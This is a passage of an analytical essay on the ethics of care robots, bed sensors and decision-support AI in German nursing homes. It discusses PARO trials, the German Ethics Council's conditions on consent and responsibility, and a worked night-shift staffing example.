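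Even if a machine saved nurses an hour a day, they would not necessarily spend that hour with residents. Remmers thinks remote monitoring could in principle free time for those who need it most, but he expects the staff shortage to prevent this. Vogler's description of the German system suggests another reason. She said that conversation and reassurance disappear from nurses' work because nobody pays for them, while washing someone's hair brings in a fee, 3.50 euros in her example. If a machine washes the hair, the nurse's visit loses the fee that paid for it, and the conversation that went with the washing never brought one in. This problem, which has more to do with billing than with robots, seems the strongest reason to take the fourth step seriously.

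A social robot might also help by giving a withdrawn person something to respond to. The best-known example is PARO, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested PARO with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three conditions. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, those in the second got the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and those in the third received their usual care.

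On video, residents with the working PARO looked at it and talked to it more than those with the switched-off seal. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received only usual care. But the working seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood and agitation, and the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Lihui Pu and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven randomised trials of social robots with older people. They likewise found promising signs for agitation, anxiety and quality of life, but no statistically significant effect when they pooled the results. Both studies are several years old, and neither covers robots that can hold a conversation.

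The Australian results show that a machine can hold the attention of someone with dementia. They do not affect the premise about responsibility, because a resident can enjoy an object that is not answerable to her. Remmers would object even to the enjoyment, since he finds it hard to refute the charge that a robot like the seal PARO degrades people with dementia by manipulating their feelings with no personal interest in them. He wants its use kept to a minimum. But he also argues that what people with dementia feel, and show in their faces, can serve as the measure of their well-being. This makes his verdict less certain, because if a woman smiles whenever the seal arrives and protests when it goes, that measure counts in its favour.

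Wright saw something similar become a problem. One resident became so attached to PARO that she would not eat or go to bed without it, and staff had to monitor how residents interacted with the seal. The robot gave carers a new reason to watch her, which is a kind of attention, but it also took up their time.

Moyle and colleagues compared PARO with a soft toy and with the usual routine. They did not include a group in which a person sat with the resident for the same 15 minutes, so a care home cannot use their trial to decide whether to buy the seal in place of an hour of a carer's time.

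## When is an assistive or AI system acceptable in care?

In her two brief mentions of technology, in a foreword and on a slide, Riedel sets no conditions for using it. The proposals that the Deutscher Ethikrat highlighted when it announced its long-term care opinion also do not settle whether a care home should buy a fall sensor, for example. But one of them, an "ethics culture" in care homes and services, is relevant to who should decide.

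The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) gives a much fuller set of conditions. Riedel did not join the Council until a few weeks later, but the conditions share some sources with her work. Andreas Kruse, from whom she and Wöhlke took the rule against treating people as objects, was a member at the time, and the Council cites Hartmut Remmers repeatedly.

### What the Council asked for in 2020

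The German Ethics Council holds that robots should complement the interaction between carers and the people they look after, not replace it. It avoids the term "nursing robot" because it could suggest that machines will one day work as nurses' equals, which the Council considers unrealistic and undesirable. A robot may find a new way to reach a goal that someone has set, but only people can choose goals responsibly and answer for them. The argument against replacement depends on a premise of this kind, which the Council states explicitly.

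The Council accepts that technology may take over some parts of care completely. Its example is the lifting robot, which may take away a calming touch but may also spare people an unwelcome closeness and leave the nurse freer to attend to them. The Council wants to protect the care relationship, and nobody can tell from the machine alone whether that relationship will suffer. It therefore asks that care guidelines state which activities technology may take over and which should stay free of robots.

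Nobody should impose a robot on the person it is meant to help. The nurse and the person should decide together if possible, and the final decision belongs to the person receiving care. Beforehand, someone has to explain the expected benefit in this particular case, the alternatives and what happens if the person refuses. People also have a right to learn about a care home's technical equipment before they register there. If the person cannot give informed consent, relatives, nurses and doctors should help to establish the person's presumed wishes. Nurses have less protection, since the Council wants managers to give "appropriate attention" to their practical experience but does not give them a veto.

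The Council reports nursing researchers' view that financial or organisational reasons, such as cutting staff, cannot by themselves justify using a robot. The Council itself recommends that spending on robots must not take money away from other areas of care or be used as an excuse not to improve nurses' working conditions.

The Council also sets two thresholds for benefit. Using a robot is justifiable only if it promotes the person's well-being "or at least does not compromise it". Before a robot becomes standard in regular care, there must be sufficient evidence that it improves the quality of care. The two thresholds are consistent if the lower one applies to one willing person and the higher one to everybody.

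### Who is responsible for what

The German Ethics Council divides responsibility among three levels. The micro-level is the encounter between a carer and the person cared for. Here the Council considers well-being, self-determination, identity and relationships, and privacy, which can conflict. For example, a feeding robot may let a woman eat without waiting for help, which makes her more independent. But if the robot leaves food on her blouse, visitors may think less of her abilities, and if she no longer needs a nurse at lunch, she may see fewer people.

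Care homes, home-care services and manufacturers are responsible at the meso-level. Developers should start from what people need instead of what engineers can build, and they should involve nurses and people in need of care from the beginning. The Council notes that men dominate the development of these machines, while most people who give and receive care are women. It warns that without proper approval procedures, the machines could end up being tested on caregivers and care recipients without controls. A home that has a robot must train its staff, maintain the machine and keep checking that the resident still needs it.

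At the macro-level, politicians, public administration and the insurers' governing bodies decide who pays for a device and who compensates residents it injures. The Council suggests liability regardless of fault, so that residents would not have to prove that somebody was careless. It also concludes that if research shows that some form of robotic help belongs to the basic standard of good care, insurance should cover it and homes may have to offer it.

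The division is meant to prevent what the Council calls an "erosion of responsibility", in which the nurse blames the device, the manager blames the manufacturer and nobody is accountable to the resident.

### Bed sensors on a night shift

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. A night nurse looks after 40 residents and makes three rounds, spending two minutes with each resident every time. The home then installs bed sensors that send an alarm when somebody gets up. The sensors replace two of the three rounds but cause 20 alarms a night, each of which takes her three minutes.

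| | Without sensors | With sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 × 40 × 2 = 240 minutes | 1 × 40 × 2 = 80 minutes |
| Alarms | none | 20 × 3 = 60 minutes |
| Total | 240 minutes | 140 minutes |

The sensors save the nurse 160 minutes of rounds but add 60 minutes of responding to alarms, so she gains 100 minutes. The gain depends on how sensitive the sensors are. With 54 alarms a night, she would have less time than before.

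The nurse could use the 100 minutes saved to sit with five residents who cannot sleep, for 20 minutes each. Or the manager could assign her more residents. Each resident now takes an average of three and a half minutes a night, two for the round and one and a half for alarms, so in the old 240 minutes she could cover 68 residents, 28 more than before. The same device would support her care only in the first case.

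German politics gives managers some reason to choose the second option. The federal government's draft care reform, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Pflegeversicherung*, complains that homes make too little targeted use of technology that relieves staff. "Relieving staff" can mean less strain for each nurse or fewer nurses per resident. The government's main financial aim is to stabilise the care insurance, which it expects to run annual deficits of more than ten billion euros from 2028. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records that the bill was still before parliament in late November, when the upper house proposed changes to it.

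How the home uses the saved time also affects consent. If one resident refuses the sensor, the nurse has to make two extra visits to her, which take four minutes, but spends an average of one and a half minutes less on alarms. Each refusal therefore adds two and a half minutes of work. With 40 residents and 100 spare minutes, the home can easily respect it. With 68 residents, the nurse has only two minutes left, so the home could not accept even one refusal without upsetting the schedule, even if the manager still handed out consent forms.

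A nurse who opens the door may notice that a resident's mouth is dry, that the sheet is wet, or that he is lying awake and crying. The sensor registers only that somebody has left the bed. Under the new system the nurse goes more often to people who move and less often to people who lie still, even though these include the people most at risk of pressure sores. A resident who never sets off an alarm used to get three visits and now gets one. Some residents will prefer this, because nobody wakes them twice a night by opening the door. Kuhlmey also raised the danger of fewer visits, which the German Ethics Council weighs against the benefit that monitoring can help people live safely and independently for longer.

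### Who decides for one resident?

Suppose one of the 40 is a retired baker with dementia who gets up at three every morning. The sensor sends an alarm, and the nurse leads him back to bed. By the home's figures, the system works perfectly because he has not fallen.

He cannot say whether he agrees to the sensor, so the people who know him have to work out what he would want. His daughter may recall that he got up at three for forty years and hated anyone fussing over him. The day nurse may have noticed that he is calmer on mornings when somebody has given him something to do, and his doctor can judge how likely he is to fall. They may all want to keep the sensor but change the response. When the alarm goes off, the nurse would make him a coffee and let him fold napkins in the kitchen for a while. That takes longer than three minutes, so it depends on the same 100 minutes.

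Riedel and Linde recommended this kind of case discussion, though applying it to a sensor is an inference from Riedel's work. The method suits such cases because the Council's 2020 criteria do not rank the considerations they list, so somebody has to weigh this baker's safety against his freedom. The discussion also leaves a record of reasons, which the team can check a month later when his condition has changed.

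But a nurse cannot call a meeting at three in the morning. She needs the team to have talked beforehand, and she needs to be able to say afterwards that the agreement did not work. The Deutscher Ethikrat recommends something similar in the 2026 opinion, which calls on homes and care services to establish a culture in which people can speak openly about moral conflicts and nurses do not have to bear rationing decisions alone. Dropping two rounds a night is a rationing decision, even if it is presented to the ward as the installation of a new device. If the team treats it as one, they have to ask which residents will be worse off.

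Even in a very good case discussion, the daughter, the nurse and the doctor can agree on coffee and napkins but can't hire a second night nurse. If the manager has already added 28 residents, the team can only decide whom to disappoint, and its members may feel that they have approved something they would never have chosen. Riedel's insistence that politicians create the conditions for good care is therefore important. Without it, an ethics culture could become a way to make nurses share the blame for a decision made above them.

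### When the software advises a doctor

The bed sensor follows a simple rule, but AI systems can also suggest what to do. The Council addressed them in its 2023 opinion *Mensch und Maschine*, which it adopted while Riedel was a member. The Council's central question is whether handing a task to a machine expands or reduces people's ability to act and to take responsibility for what they do. It examined medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, but not nursing. In medicine, it accepts that AI can take over narrowly defined tasks but rejects the complete replacement of doctors, even when staff are short. The same reasoning seems to apply to nurses, but that is an inference, and attributing it to Riedel would be a further one.

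Suppose a hospital program uses a patient's pulse and blood values to flag possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor sees the warning, examines the patient and can disagree with it. The main danger is that the doctor trusts the program too much or stops looking for what it cannot detect.

In the care home, the danger arises when the sensor sends no alarm, because the nurse then stays away and no one has judged that the resident is well. Doctors can make the same mistake when the program gives no warning about a patient, but hospital staff normally have other reasons to see that patient during the day. The home installed its sensors so that the nurse could skip the visit. The resident also lives with the sensor in her bedroom, perhaps for years, while the hospital patient will probably be monitored by the software for only a week or two.

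Learning systems could make the care home more like the hospital, for example if a program used months of data to suggest whom the nurse should visit first. In 2020 the German Ethics Council thought it unclear whether people would accept care that relied on machine learning they could not understand, but it insisted that better AI would not release carers or institutions from their responsibilities. The night nurse must therefore be free to ignore the suggested order and have enough time to do so.

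### What managers and nurses say

People who run long-term care in Germany appear to want sensors more than robots. *Pflege-Monitoring ja, Roboter nein* ("Care monitoring yes, robots no", 2026) reports a survey by the GKV-Spitzenverband, the association of statutory health insurers. Between March and May 2026, 977 people from all 16 German states took part, including managers of care homes and home-care services and people from professional associations, politics and research. About 70 percent worked in facilities that provide care directly. The association asked how well they knew 13 digital technologies, how relevant they found them and which three they would put first.

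This is useful evidence about what homes are likely to buy, but weak evidence about whether the purchases would meet the Council's conditions, since a manager can prefer monitoring because it protects residents, because it saves a staff post or because it already works. The GKV-Spitzenverband also does not list residents among the respondents. Members of the public were more favourable to robots in an older survey by the Centre for Quality in Care, which the German Ethics Council cites. Three quarters approved of a robot that reminds people to drink or take their medicine, and half approved of one that helps them use the toilet. But they were judging a hypothetical robot that worked perfectly, whereas the managers had to choose priorities among 13 technologies.

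The 2026 result suggests that people in the debate have worried too much about humanoid robots at the bedside. A care home that would never buy one may install many sensors without any ethical discussion, because a sensor doesn't look like a replacement for anyone.

An earlier German project, *PfleKoRo*, was meant to produce a robotic arm that holds and repositions bedridden people, and its developers first asked nurses and patients for their views. For *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022), the project team held three focus groups with 16 nurses and interviewed four patients and four relatives in May and June 2021. The nurses feared that the arm might break a bone if a patient tensed up, and that it would make more work. One expected that an employer who had paid a lot for it would insist on its use. Another pointed out that a colleague helping to turn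 a patient may spot a wound and mention it, which the robot could not do.

After watching a video of a robot arm, six of the eight patients and relatives raised the staffing ratio. They and the nurses worried that homes might count the robot as a member of staff. The team had asked about negative consequences, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these worries are. Many participants also made hopeful remarks.

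The team turned the concerns into a list of risks, set design requirements to reduce them and chose ways to test whether the robot met these requirements. This comes close to the participation the Council had asked for a year earlier. But all four patients were in intensive care, and everyone had to be mentally fit enough for an interview, so the retired baker would not have qualified. Engineers can also adjust how hard the arm presses on someone's skin, but the concern that patients and relatives raised most often was that managers would cut posts, which no robot design can prevent.

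### Are these conditions too general to rule anything out?

The requirements that a device serve well-being, respect self-determination and complement human care are so general that the seller of almost any device could agree to them. Several of the German Ethics Council's demands also include the words "if possible", and a busy care home will often find that it cannot meet them. The Council wants guidelines to name areas that should stay free of robots but names none itself.

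The criticism is fair about devices, because the conditions hardly ever rule out a type of machine. They are more effective at ruling out particular uses. The schedule with 68 residents fails several conditions, because the nurse visits most people less, nobody can refuse, and its only purpose is to save staff. It would also be hard to reconcile with the minimum that Riedel wants to protect even under scarcity. Keeping the same sensors with 40 residents could be acceptable, as long as those who refuse still get their three visits.

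Under the evidence requirement, a home that wanted to give every resident with dementia a robotic seal as standard care would have to show that the seal improves the residents' care, and the Australian trial of PARO makes that difficult. One resident who loves the seal could still keep it under the lower threshold.

Suppose sensors prevent two falls a year, but each quiet resident receives two fewer visits a night. Under the Council's criteria, the home should consider both effects, but the criteria do not specify how much weight to give each. Case discussions can set the weights for one person, but a home with one night nurse also needs a rule for all 40 residents.

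The larger weakness is that recommendations are not binding. The Council itself points to expert standards of nursing quality as a possible remedy. Under German law, the care insurers and the providers' associations must arrange for these standards, which bind all registered care facilities. In 2020 there was no such standard for robotics. A standard for bed sensors could require a home to keep the same number of residents per night nurse after installing them, and an inspector could check this on the duty roster.
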